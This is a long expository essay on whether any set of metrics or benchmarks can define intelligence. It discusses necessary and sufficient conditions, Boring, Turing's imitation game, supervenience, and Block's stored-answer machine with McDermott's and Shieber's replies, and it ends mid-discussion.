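# Can Any Set of Metrics Define Intelligence? Necessary Conditions, Sufficient Conditions and Benchmarks

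## The claim and the words it uses

People ascribe intelligence to one another, to some animals and, increasingly, to machines. Psychologists have tried to measure it with tests for more than a century, and computer scientists now test their programs in a similar way. People have long disagreed about whether any set of such measurements could define intelligence. One side claims that no set of measurable criteria is both necessary and sufficient for it. For any proposed set, there is, or at least could be, an intelligent system that fails to meet it or an unintelligent one that does. The other side thinks there is a set of measurements, with a rule for combining them, that all intelligent systems meet and no others do, and that someone may yet find it even if every proposal so far has faults.

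A set of metrics that defined intelligence would be useful because people who disagree about whether an octopus, a patient who can no longer speak or a chatbot is intelligent could settle the question by measurement. Sometimes money depends on the answer. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Microsoft and OpenAI revised their contract in October 2025 so that an independent panel of experts must verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI has reached it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", which leaves the panel to decide which work is economically valuable and how much of it is "most".

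### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A metric is a procedure that assigns a number to a system, such as its score on a vocabulary test or the seconds it needs to get through a maze. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. To get a yes-or-no answer from either, someone has to choose a threshold, the value at which the answer changes. If there are several metrics, they also have to choose a rule for combining them, such as requiring a system to pass every one, pass any one, or average above some figure. "Scores at least 80 on this benchmark" is a condition that a system either meets or doesn't.

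A condition is necessary for intelligence if every intelligent system meets it, and sufficient if only intelligent systems meet it. A condition that is both necessary and sufficient defines intelligence. In symbols, where *I(x)* means "x is intelligent" and *M(x)* means "x meets the condition", the condition is necessary if *I(x)* implies *M(x)* for every x, and sufficient if *M(x)* implies *I(x)* for every x.

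Necessary and sufficient conditions can fully define a triangle, which is a closed plane figure with exactly three straight sides. Having straight sides is necessary but not sufficient, since squares have them too. Being an equilateral triangle is sufficient but not necessary. Being closed, plane, straight-sided and three-sided are each necessary, and together they are sufficient. A metric can also define triangles among polygons. The interior angles of a polygon with *n* sides add up to (*n* − 2) × 180 degrees, so a polygon is a triangle exactly when its angles add up to 180 degrees. Someone could therefore sort every polygon correctly by measuring its angles, without counting its sides.

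The protractor rule only has to pick out the same figures as the word "triangle", even though it doesn't give the word's meaning. We know it does because we already had a definition of "triangle" and could prove the match from it. Intelligence has no agreed definition, so people can only check a proposed set of metrics against cases they already feel sure about, and they disagree about which cases those are.

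A set of metrics can also fail as a definition in two separate ways. If an intelligent system fails the test, passing is not necessary for intelligence, though it may still be sufficient. If an unintelligent system passes, passing is not sufficient, though it may still be necessary. Either case is enough to show that the particular set doesn't define intelligence. The claim that no set can define it is harder to establish, because it covers every set anyone could write down, and the failure of many proposals doesn't prove that the next one will fail.

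### Defining, measuring and giving evidence

A test of intelligence might define intelligence, measure how much of it there is, or give evidence that it is present. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing these uses. A thermometer measures temperature without defining it. A fever is evidence of infection, and doctors check for it even though some infected people have no fever and some fevers have other causes. An objection to one use of an intelligence test may therefore not apply to the others.

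Psychologists who measure intelligence usually treat it as a construct, something they cannot observe and have to infer from patterns in performance. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) accordingly gives two definitions of human intelligence. The abstract one is a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal through perceptual and cognitive processes. The operational one, meant to guide the building of tests, replaces the goal with a novel standardized task that has objectively correct answers. Having both definitions allows researchers to ask whether a test is valid, that is, whether a score justifies a conclusion about the capacity. That question cannot arise if the test simply defines intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) makes the same point about measurement in general, that a method that exhausts the meaning of a concept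 is automatically and uninterestingly valid.

For evidence, the useful distinctions come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, which separates four things that people may mean when they say that passing a test shows intelligence:

- Passing is logically necessary and sufficient for intelligence.
- Passing is logically sufficient, though an intelligent system might fail.
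- Passing is a criterion, which justifies the verdict unless something else we learn overturns it.
- Passing makes intelligence more probable, by an amount that depends on how hard the test was and how often the system passed.

Only the first kind of test on that list would supply a defining set. Someone can therefore deny that any defining set exists and still use benchmarks as evidence, perhaps very strong evidence, without contradiction.

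Whether a system is intelligent at all is also a different question from whether it is more intelligent than another. We can rank people by height without deciding who counts as tall, and we can agree that two people are tall without knowing which is taller. Ordinary intelligence tests are used for ranking. As Gignac and Szodorai note, the main purpose of a psychological test is to compare people, and nobody doubts that the people tested have some intelligence. A metric can rank systems without a threshold. To decide from the ranking which systems are intelligent, someone must add a threshold, and the ranking doesn't show where to put it.

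### Boring and the tests

The boldest attempt to define intelligence by the tests themselves came out of a public dispute over American intelligence testing. After the First World War, Army psychologists reported that the average American had a "mental age" of about fourteen, and the journalist Walter Lippmann criticized the tests in the *New Republic*. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, Lippmann (1922) warned that readers easily mistake an intelligence test for a measure like a foot rule or a pair of scales because its results are numbers. He pointed out that people have learned to isolate length and weight wherever they occur, in soldiers or in heaps of bricks.

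The Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring published *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* in the same magazine in 1923. He starts from a few regularities: people differ widely in their scores, an adult's score hardly changes on retesting, and a second test ranks people in roughly the same order as the first. From these he concludes that "Intelligence is what the tests test," the line that made the article famous.

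This claim is much more modest in Boring's article than it sounds out of context. He applies it only to *measurable* intelligence, calls it narrow, and offers it as a starting point until observation allows psychologists to extend it. He grants that the everyday meaning is far broader and wishes his colleagues had picked a technical term instead. He says that no test of pure intelligence exists, because every test draws on some special ability, such as arithmetic, along with the "common factor" all tests share. He is not puzzled that some competent army surgeons scored low, since they had the skill and had merely taken longer to acquire it.

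As a candidate for a defining set of metrics, Boring's formula is certain only because it is stipulated, and it applies to a restricted population that excludes animals. He writes that a maze or puzzle-box cannot count as a test of intelligence in his sense until someone shows that performance on it correlates with performance on the other tests. The same would presumably apply to a test for machines. So the definition doesn't help with animals or machines, the cases where people most want one.

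Four years later, the physicist Percy Bridgman turned a similar idea into a general doctrine. He wrote that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" by which we measure it. Psychologists took this up as operationism, a word Boring seems to have coined. Bridgman saw that, strictly speaking, two ways of measuring length would then give two concepts of length. By the same reasoning, two intelligence tests would give two concepts of intelligence, and the question of whether a system is intelligent would have to specify the test. Bridgman later admitted that his statement about concepts, taken out of context, went too far.

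### Turing's game

The British mathematician Alan Turing took a different approach and offered no definition. His paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" Turing says that if ordinary usage fixed the meaning of the words, an opinion poll could answer the question, which he considers absurd. He replaces the question with a game.

The game has three players: a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C). C sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and has to work out which is the man. Questions and answers are typed so that C can't judge by voice. A tries to mislead C, and B tries to help. Turing then asks whether C will guess wrong as often when a machine takes A's part. Later in the paper a man plays B, and in most modern accounts the interrogator talks to a machine and a person and has to pick out the machine.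 C may ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and an addition. The witness takes thirty seconds to answer the addition and is wrong by a hundred.

This is a behavioural test because it considers only what a system outputs, not how the system produces it. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Those figures were a forecast, though many people quote them as the pass mark. Turing fixed no duration, number of rounds or score, so it is hard to say whether a machine has passed. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed decisively in 2025. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in an entry that mentions ChatGPT-4 but not GPT-4.5, no reported test had kept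 to Turing's conditions. The dates may explain part of the difference, but without an official pass mark the two sides could disagree about the same transcript.

Turing's text suggests that he didn't mean his game as a definition. He raises the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He calls this objection very strong, but answers that we needn't worry about it if a machine does play well. That answer makes sense only if success counts in favour of thinking and failure doesn't count against it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry therefore treats success as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, "and therefore not a definition", and cites a 1952 broadcast in which Turing said that he didn't want to give one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the test favours a weaker reading,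 in which success only raises the probability of intelligence. In a well-known objection, Ned Block imagined a machine that replies by looking up answers written in advance. His objection threatens the claim that passing is logically sufficient much more than the claim that passing is good evidence.

### Seventy-one definitions

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71 definitions, of which 18 come from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Many paraphrase one another, but some differ in substance. The psychologist Anne Anastasi describes intelligence as a composite of the abilities a particular culture requires for survival and advancement, while Arthur Jensen describes it as a single general factor running through all types of performance. The AI researcher Roger Schank wrote that "intelligence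 means getting better over time", while Marvin Minsky called it "the ability to solve hard problems". A finished chess program that beats every human but never learns anything arguably has some intelligence by Minsky's definition and none by Schank's.

Legg and Hutter call the conclusion that the search is hopeless "too strong". They pick out what the definitions share (an agent, an environment, success at goals, adaptability) and propose their own, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They also concede that it is hard to call any one definition objectively correct. In their favor, the number of definitions proves little, since people can define a word in 71 ways and still apply it to the same cases. But their summary leaves out Anastasi's reference to culture and Boring's reference to tests, so they are choosing among the definitions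 as well as combining them. Their definition also describes a quantity, so we could use it to judge which of two agents is more intelligent, but it includes no threshold for being intelligent at all.

Gignac and Szodorai find the same mixture of agreement and disagreement among psychologists. In a 1986 survey, two dozen experts gave two dozen definitions, yet 52 professors later signed a single definition that lists reasoning, planning, problem-solving, abstract thought and quick learning, among other things. Gignac and Szodorai object that this is a list of examples rather than a concept. They also fault Legg and Hutter for not requiring that the goals be novel. This requirement matters a great deal for machines, because a system that does well on tasks it trained for shows, in their terms, achievement or expertise rather than intelligence. They judged the AI systems of 2024 to be showing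 achievement or expertise.

### What "general" adds

General intelligence, in the sense most useful for comparing machines with people, is competence over a wide range of tasks, or the ability to acquire it. A chess program can lack it however well it plays chess. Psychologists also use "general intelligence" for the common factor that Boring and Jensen had in mind, which is meant to explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. A machine with a separate module for every task could have broad competence without the common factor.

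Writers on AGI use the term in several ways. The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced it in 1997, and it spread in the following decade. OpenAI's charter ties it to paid work. Others want flexible reasoning and autonomy on tasks not specified beforehand, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed grading systems by level, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recounts. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a definition closer to a battery of tests. A system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. For example, a system that outperformed people at most existing jobs but could not learn a new one would be AGI under OpenAI's charter but not under any definition that requires the ability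 to learn.

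## What a set of metrics would have to do

When a set of metrics is proposed as a definition of intelligence, critics often object to the rule for combining the scores, such as its pass mark, but a defender can always change the rule. To show that the metrics couldn't define intelligence under any rule, a critic has to find a fault in the metrics themselves. A short proof shows exactly what that fault would be.

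### The same-scores condition

A set of metrics gives each system *s* a list of scores, *m(s)*. A rule *f* turns these scores into a verdict, "intelligent" or "not intelligent". The metrics and the rule together define intelligence if, for every system *s*, the rule's verdict *f(m(s))* equals *I(s)*, the verdict the system deserves.

Such a rule exists if and only if no two systems with the same scores deserve different verdicts. The proof has two halves:

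- Suppose the rule *f* exists, and that systems *s* and *t* have the same scores, so *m(s)* = *m(t)*. Then *I(s)* = *f(m(s))* = *f(m(t))* = *I(t)*, and the two deserve the same verdict.
- Suppose instead that systems with the same scores always deserve the same verdict. Build *f* as a table. Next to each list of scores that some system gets, enter the verdict that all systems with that list share. Next to any other list, enter "not intelligent", which does no harm because no system has those scores. Then *f(m(s))* = *I(s)* for every *s*.

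Philosophers call this relation supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the slogan "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". Its example is a forger who copies an El Greco molecule for molecule. The copy must have the same shape, weight and arrangement of colours as the original, because those supervene on the molecules, but it can differ in price and in who painted it. For any set of metrics, we can ask whether intelligence supervenes on the scores, as the colours do on the molecules, or whether two systems with the same scores can differ in intelligence, as the two paintings can differ in price.

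How hard the condition is to meet depends on which systems the word "every" covers. If it covers only systems that exist today, someone could meet it by adding a metric so fine that no two of them tie, such as the time in nanoseconds that each takes over a long task. But the table would then just list known systems with their known verdicts, and it would be no guide to the next system. A definition has to cover systems that nobody has built, and it may have to cover systems that nobody could build. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a law of physics that ties a metal's electrical conductivity to its thermal conductivity. Two metals can't differ in one without differing in the other, but only because the laws of nature happen to be as they are. A set of metrics might likewise sort every physically possible system correctly and fail on one that is merely conceivable.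 That failure would matter to someone who wants to analyse the concept, but much less to someone who wants a test to use.

The proof shows that a rule exists, but not that anyone could write it down, because the table may have infinitely many rows. The rule would then be an endless list of alternatives: a system is intelligent if it has these scores, or these, or these, and so on. Glanzberg, in *Supervenience and Infinitary Logic*, observes that discussions of supervenience are full of such infinite "or" statements, and that some philosophers have been troubled by their infinite length alone.

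A theorem in logic guarantees a finite definition, but it has stronger requirements. Suppose a theory in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some") fixes what a term applies to once we know what the other terms apply to. Then, according to *Beth's theorem and Craig's theorem*, an explicit definition of the term, with necessary and sufficient conditions, follows from the theory. nLab's *Beth definability theorem* traces the idea to Alessandro Padoa in 1900 and the first proof for predicate logic to Evert Beth in 1953. Applying the theorem here would require a theory that connects test scores to intelligence tightly enough to settle every case, and nobody has one.

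Even a short, usable rule that got every verdict right wouldn't explain why those scores go with intelligence. Supervenience is only a pattern in which two things vary together. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, philosophers worried early on that supervenience might only be a sign that one thing determines another, rather than the determining relation itself.

### Five systems and two metrics

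Suppose there are two metrics, arithmetic and conversation, and that everyone agrees on the verdicts for four systems.

| System | Arithmetic | Conversation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | Intelligent |
| B | 2 | 9 | Intelligent |
| C | 2 | 2 | Not intelligent |
| D, a calculator | 20 | 0 | Not intelligent |

The two metrics can sort all four correctly if the rule requires a total of at least 11 and a score of at least 2 on each metric. Separate minimums alone can't exclude C. A has to pass, so the minimum for conversation can't be higher than 2, and B has to pass, so the minimum for arithmetic can't be higher than 2 either. C scores 2 on both. Requiring only a total of at least 11 admits A and B and excludes C, which has 4, but it also admits the calculator, which has 20.

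Other rules sort the four systems equally well. One such rule requires the arithmetic score plus six times the conversation score to be at least 21. A gets 21 and B gets 56, so both pass, while C gets 14 and D gets 20, so both fail. But a system that talks fluently and can barely add, scoring 1 in arithmetic and 10 in conversation, passes this rule with 61 and fails the earlier one because its arithmetic score is below 2. Both rules fit the agreed cases, so we can't use those cases to choose between the rules when they disagree about a new one.

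A and B both pass, although neither beats the other on both metrics. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticizes the common picture in which narrow AI, human-level AI and superintelligence lie along a single line, and a pair like A and B fits that picture poorly. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a comparison can leave some pairs unranked, and a rule can still pass both members of such a pair.

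If we add a system E with A's scores, (9, 2), and the verdict "not intelligent", any rule based on these two metrics will give the same answer for A and E and be wrong about one of them, whatever its weights or thresholds. A defender of the two metrics has to add another metric on which A and E differ, dispute one of the verdicts, or argue that E could not exist.

Wang describes a realistic case of this kind. He writes *S(t)* for a system's problem-solving score at time *t* and *S′(t)* for the rate at which the score is changing, and he notes that a system with a high score may be unable to learn. Suppose A is a learner that has reached (9, 2) so far, and E is a finished program that will always score (9, 2). By Minsky's definition, which doesn't mention learning, both systems could be intelligent, in which case E is not a counterexample. Wang thinks the rate is closer to what people mean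 by intelligence. If he is right, E is a counterexample to the two metrics, but a third metric, how much a system's scores change after practice, would separate E from A.

To show that no set works, a critic therefore needs a pair like A and E for every permissible set, though the pair can differ from set to set. A single pair that tied on every permissible metric would be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes how philosophers use such pairs to rule out a whole type of definition before anyone has proposed a specific one. One of its examples concerns the theory that we know a fact by perception when the fact causes our belief in the right way. Alvin Goldman imagined someone who sees a real barn in a district that, unknown to him, is full of fake ones. His belief has the same kind of cause as that of someone looking at a barn in ordinary countryside, yet he doesn't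 seem to know that it is a barn. If he doesn't, the theory fails whichever kind of cause it specifies. Ned Block's stored-answer machine would serve as E for behavioural tests. The entry adds that these arguments remain controversial, because opponents can deny that the imagined cases are possible.

### What may count as a metric

If anything at all may count as a metric, the claim that no defining set exists is false. Let one metric assign 1 to every intelligent system and 0 to everything else. "Scores 1" is then both necessary and sufficient for intelligence. The logic is sound, since any set of properties supervenes on itself. A perfect measure of the *lack* of intelligence would do equally well. These metrics are useless because we would have to know the verdict before we could work out the score, but the bare claim doesn't require a defining set to be useful. Both sides therefore need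 to say which metrics they will allow. Four demands rule out the cheap successes:

- **Finitely many metrics.** With one metric for every question that anyone could ever ask, the scores would record everything a system might say in reply. The "definition" would then tell us only that intelligence depends somehow on a system's answers.
- **A stated procedure for each.** Two testers who follow the procedure should get the same number, apart from measurement error. "Depth of understanding, from 1 to 10" is not a metric until someone explains how to arrive at the figure.
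- **No prior verdict built in, either to the metrics or to the rule.** A panel of experts who vote on whether a system is intelligent follow a procedure and produce a number, but they need some idea of intelligence before they can vote. Turing's interrogator is a borderline case, since he has to judge who is who and needn't decide whether either player is intelligent.
- **No dependence on arbitrary conventions.** "Total at least 11" treats a point of arithmetic as worth a point of conversation. A system with (5, 5) fails with 10. If the examiners start awarding two points for each correct sum, the same performance becomes (10, 5) and passes with 15. Anyone who adds scores together needs a reason for the rate at which one makes up for the other.

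These demands also exclude a less obvious trick. Every computer program is a string of symbols, so someone could number all possible programs and use each program's number as its score. This single metric has a stated procedure, and nobody has to judge intelligence to apply it. No two different programs get the same score, so if intelligence depends only on the program, the metric automatically meets the same-scores condition. But the rule would have to list a verdict for each program, so the verdicts would be built into it. A different numbering would also need a different list.

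Legg and Hutter set similar standards in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006). They wanted a definition that wasn't limited to particular senses, environments, goals or hardware, and a measure that was ideally "formally expressed, objective, and practically realisable". Even a clearly stated procedure isn't practically realisable if it would take too long to carry out.

Another way to guarantee that scores match verdicts about intelligence is to define intelligence by the scores, as Boring did. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) defends a numerical definition against the charge that it merely redefines the word. It replies that the charge presupposes a "real" intelligence that the definition could miss, and that no consensus definition exists. It argues that if intelligence is a natural kind (a grouping found in nature, like a chemical element), the proposed quantity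 measures it, and if it isn't, the quantity still measures something physical that helps to explain things. The second claim is reasonable, but the first assumes what it needs to show, because a system outside the natural kind might still score highly.

The paper also makes a testable claim about how people judge intelligence. It proposes that people dismiss things with very little capacity, such as rocks and rivers, then estimate how many different correct responses a system gives across situations, and notice whether an output is new or only reworded. Evidence that people judge this way would give the definition some support beyond stipulation.

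### Five claims that people run together

Someone who says that metrics can't define intelligence may mean any of five things:

- **No proposed set works.** This is a claim about the proposals so far. Amii's *What is Intelligence?*, from a Canadian AI institute, lists memory, learning, generalization and adaptability as requirements for intelligence, but adds that not every agent that meets all four is intelligent.
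- **No finite behavioural set can work.** This covers future proposals as well, provided they look only at outputs. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that no set of benchmarks with specific problems and known answers can be sufficient to demonstrate generality, because there are many ways to reach a correct answer without general intelligence. That is a narrower claim, since a behavioural test could also measure learning or ask questions that have no known answer.
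- **No set works until someone chooses a range of tasks.** Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, holds that calling a system AGI has no definite meaning until the speaker names a task distribution, which is a list of possible tasks with a weight for each.
- **No procedure can decide the matter.** Majumdar also argues that no computer program could take the description of any system whatever and always say correctly whether the system meets his definition of AGI.
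- **The concept is too indeterminate for any set to match.** On this view, some systems have no correct verdict. Steven Pinker goes further in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more…*, an exchange on his website, where he calls the concept of general intelligence "meaningless". He exempts the common factor that psychologists infer from test scores.

The failure of every proposal so far implies none of the other four claims. Amii's list may need only one more requirement.

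If the concept of intelligence is indeterminate, there is no correct verdict on whether some systems are intelligent. No set of metrics that gives a verdict on every system could then match the concept, whether it is an existing proposal or any other finite set of behavioural metrics, and no procedure could decide every case. A defender could add a rule that returns "no verdict" for the doubtful systems, but this helps only if it is clear which systems are doubtful. Indeterminacy also trivially implies that no set works before someone chooses a range of tasks. But people who make that point usually mean that a set could work once the tasks are chosen, which would require the choice of tasks to settle the doubtful cases too.

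The claim about behavioural sets doesn't imply that the concept of intelligence is indeterminate. Anyone who argues from a system like E must hold that E is clearly not intelligent, and so must think the concept is definite in at least that case. The claim also doesn't rule out every defining set, because a metric can record how a system produces its answers, for example how much memory it uses. To conclude that no set of any kind works, a critic must also assume that only behaviour may count, and none of the four demands includes that assumption.

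Even if a definition of intelligence depends on the choice of tasks, there could still be a defining set of metrics for each choice. Majumdar himself defines AGI by nine requirements, including breadth, adaptivity and robustness. His definition applies once someone has fixed the tasks, scoring, pass marks and resource budget (the computation, memory, time and data a system may use). On this view, a proposal that doesn't state its tasks is incomplete, but that is no reason to reject one that does.

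A property can also be well defined even if no procedure can decide which systems have it. "This program will eventually stop" has an exact meaning, but no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it is true. Majumdar's argument about procedures concerns a property that he has already defined. But undecidability limits the choice of metrics. If every metric in a defining set, and the rule, were a calculation sure to finish, running them would decide which systems have the property. An undecidable property therefore can't be defined by such a set, which excludes any finite set of behavioural tests with time limits and a computable rule. A defining set could still exist if it included an exactly specified quantity that no calculation can always produce, such as the number of tasks, out of infinitely many, that a system would fail. Whether such a quantity counts as a metric depends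 on whether a "stated procedure" must always finish.

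## Whether passing a test can be enough

To show that no set of behavioural metrics is sufficient for intelligence, a critic needs an unintelligent system whose outputs match those of an intelligent one. The philosopher Ned Block offers his stored-answer machine as such a system in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

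### Block's stored-answer machine

Block first makes the view he is attacking as hard to refute as he can. A definition that counted a system as intelligent whenever it fooled a judge would be easy to refute, because judges are gullible. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting keywords and returning stock phrases, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore removes the judge and supposes that someone has found an objective way to tell whether a reply is sensible. He also considers a system's capacity rather than its performance, so a lucky run doesn't make a system intelligent, and a paralysed person or a clever person pretending to be stupid still qualifies. The resulting view is that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. By "intelligence"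 Block means having thought or reason at all, rather than having more of it than someone else.

The usual objections to defining mental states by behaviour don't count against the claim that this capacity is sufficient for intelligence. Someone can act as if in pain without feeling any, but it is hard to see how anything could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent. Block offers his machine as a counterexample to the claim.

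A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of conversations that fit into an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagines a very large team that goes through them all and selects those in which one party's side is sensible, which a machine then stores. To keep the replies consistent, the team might choose replies his Aunt Bertha would give. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the interrogator's second sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and so on.

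A tidier version stores the replies as a tree, with one reply for each remark the interrogator might make first, one for each remark that might follow each of those, and so on. If there are *n* possible remarks at each turn and *k* turns, the tree holds *n* + *n*² + … + *nᵏ* replies. With ten possible remarks and three turns, that is 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 replies.

The machine looks up each reply using everything the interrogator has said so far, so its replies can refer back to earlier remarks. It can also appear to learn if the team writes better answers for later turns. So measuring how much a system improves with practice wouldn't distinguish Aunt Bertha from this machine.

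Block's verdict is that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. His argument has four premises:

1. Only finitely many conversations fit into a test of a given length, so someone could in principle write down a sensible reply for every point in all of them.
2. A machine that looks up those replies has the capacity to respond sensibly throughout the test, whatever the interrogator says.
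3. The machine has no intelligence of its own.
4. If a capacity is sufficient for intelligence, no possible system has the capacity without the intelligence, and "possible" includes systems that nobody could ever build.

So the capacity to respond sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence. If Aunt Bertha is intelligent, psychologism follows too. She and the machine could give the same replies to every question, so the difference in their intelligence must lie in how they produce those replies. The pair would also violate the same-scores condition for every behavioural metric that can be measured within the hour.

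Block thinks the argument extends from typed conversation to behaviour of every kind. Martians could be intelligent even if their eyes worked like film cameras, sending the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. At a given resolution, only finitely many such pictures exist, so only finitely many sequences of them fit into an hour. A team could in principle write down a response to each sequence, and a robot could then act on the stored responses.

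### Can a table cover every conversation?

Premise 1, that someone could write down all the replies, depends on the test having a time limit. A tester could refuse to announce one and stop at a random moment. Block answers that any test a person can pass has a maximum length, because people die. A definition that required an endless test would therefore exclude human beings.

A defender of the test might say that people with unlimited life, memory and patience would keep conversing forever, whereas the machine would run out of stored replies. Block agrees, but to say this the defender has to separate our language-processing mechanisms from our memory and motivation, and so is no longer judging by behaviour alone.

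*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* uses arithmetic to argue that the rulebook in John Searle's "Chinese room" can't be a lookup table. In Searle's thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following the rulebook. A Chinese speaker can ask him for the sum of any two whole numbers, so there are infinitely many possible questions. A table would need an entry for each, so a finite rulebook must instead contain a procedure, such as adding digit by digit and carrying.

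The proof is sound, but it concerns all of arithmetic, which no test covers. If nobody can type a number longer than 1,000 digits during the test, the machine has only a finite number of sums to store, at most about 10²⁰⁰⁰. The paper grants that Block's challenge appears to survive for conversations of limited length, and argues against the machine on other grounds.

Premise 2, that the machine would respond sensibly throughout, needs more care than Block gives it. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) points out that the replies need plausible timing as well as sensible text. Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so judges could identify a machine that answered both at the same speed. The table therefore has to store a time for every character. The judges also mustn't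 compare transcripts, because the tree always gives the same replies to the same remarks. And a table finished last year can't discuss this morning's news, although Block says that the team could imitate an intelligent castaway who has heard no news for twenty-five years.

These complications require a larger table or put conditions on the test, but none of them shows that a table couldn't pass the test. Both premises therefore hold for any test with a fixed time limit and judges who don't confer.

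### Is the machine really unintelligent?

Block defends premise 3, that the machine has no intelligence of its own, with cases in which performance is misleading. In one, Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, playing white in one game and black in the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so the grandmasters are in effect playing each other, and we can't judge Jones's intelligence from his play.

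Stuart Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) describes a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's remarks to the other judge. The program needs almost no storage, so anyone could build it. To rule it out, a tester has to know that the system isn't passing messages to somebody else, and the transcript alone doesn't show that.

Block's case doesn't rest only on copying, because he says the machine would be just as unintelligent if its table had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no authors to copy. In his view, it lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, though he admits that he can't say much about what that is. He doesn't think he has to, because if a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a theory of life. That is a fair reply as long as the machine is as clearly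 unintelligent as a paper clip is lifeless.

McDermott denies that it is. He agrees with Block about a table written by people, which in his view only passes on their thoughts after a delay. But the same table could have a different origin. Suppose, as much of cognitive science does, that a computer program could model Aunt Bertha's mind, leaving aside whether it would be conscious, and suppose that this program is intelligent. It runs in a loop: it reads a remark, works out a reply from what it knows, updates what it knows and waits for the next remark. Another program could rewrite it automatically, in steps that never change its replies:

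- Replace the instruction to read a remark with a separate branch for every possible remark.
- In each branch the remark is now fixed, so work out the reply and the updated knowledge in advance, and store them.
- Repeat this for the next remark in every branch until the hour runs out, and then discard the stored knowledge, since every reply that depended on it is already in place.

The result is Block's table, a gigantic list of instructions of the form "if the interrogator has said this so far, print that". McDermott asks at which step the intelligence disappeared, and he sees no plausible answer.

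For example, suppose a program keeps a running total of the digits someone types. The rewritten version for two turns has 110 lines, 10 for the first digit and 100 for the possible pairs. One line reads "if the digits so far are 3 and 4, print 7". The new program never adds anything, because all the adding took place during the rewriting.

The same seems to be true of Aunt Bertha. To fill in her replies, the rewriting program has to carry out the model's reasoning for every possible conversation. McDermott calls the rewriting mindless. But if the model thinks when it works out a reply, then the rewriting involves the same thinking, and the table only stores the results. That is close to his own reason for dismissing a table written by people. Nor does the lack of a sharp boundary prove that nothing changed, since some men are bald and others aren't, even though we can't say which lost hair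 makes a man bald.

McDermott also argues that the tree alone doesn't show that a machine is trivial. Any computer that runs for an hour can pass through only finitely many states, so we could draw all its possible histories as a tree like Block's, whether it runs a sophisticated program or a lookup table. This is right, but it also helps Block, because the two programs then differ only in how they get from one state to the next, which is a difference in processing.

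McDermott concludes only that nobody can dismiss out of hand the possibility that the table is intelligent, though he acknowledges that just about everybody does. Premise 3 therefore rests on a widely shared judgement about the table. Block gives reasons for this judgement but no proof.

### A machine too big for the universe

To estimate the size of his machine, Block supposes that 10¹⁵ twenty-word sentences make sense and that an hour's test contains about a hundred sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The tree is smaller because it stores only one reply to each remark. If the interrogator types fifty of the hundred sentences, the tree needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies.

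McDermott allows longer remarks, of up to 85 words, drawn mostly from a list of the 10,000 most common words. He estimates that there are about 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks per turn and that a tree for fifty turns would have about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes, though his figures multiply out to 10¹⁸³⁵⁰. For comparison, the volume of the observable universe is about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths. The Planck length is roughly the smallest distance that has a clear meaning in current physics.

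Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This is premise 4. Shieber accepts the logical point and asks how much we would have to relax our idea of proof before passing a test could rule the machine out. He uses the interactive proof, a method from computer science in which a verifier becomes convinced of something by questioning a prover.

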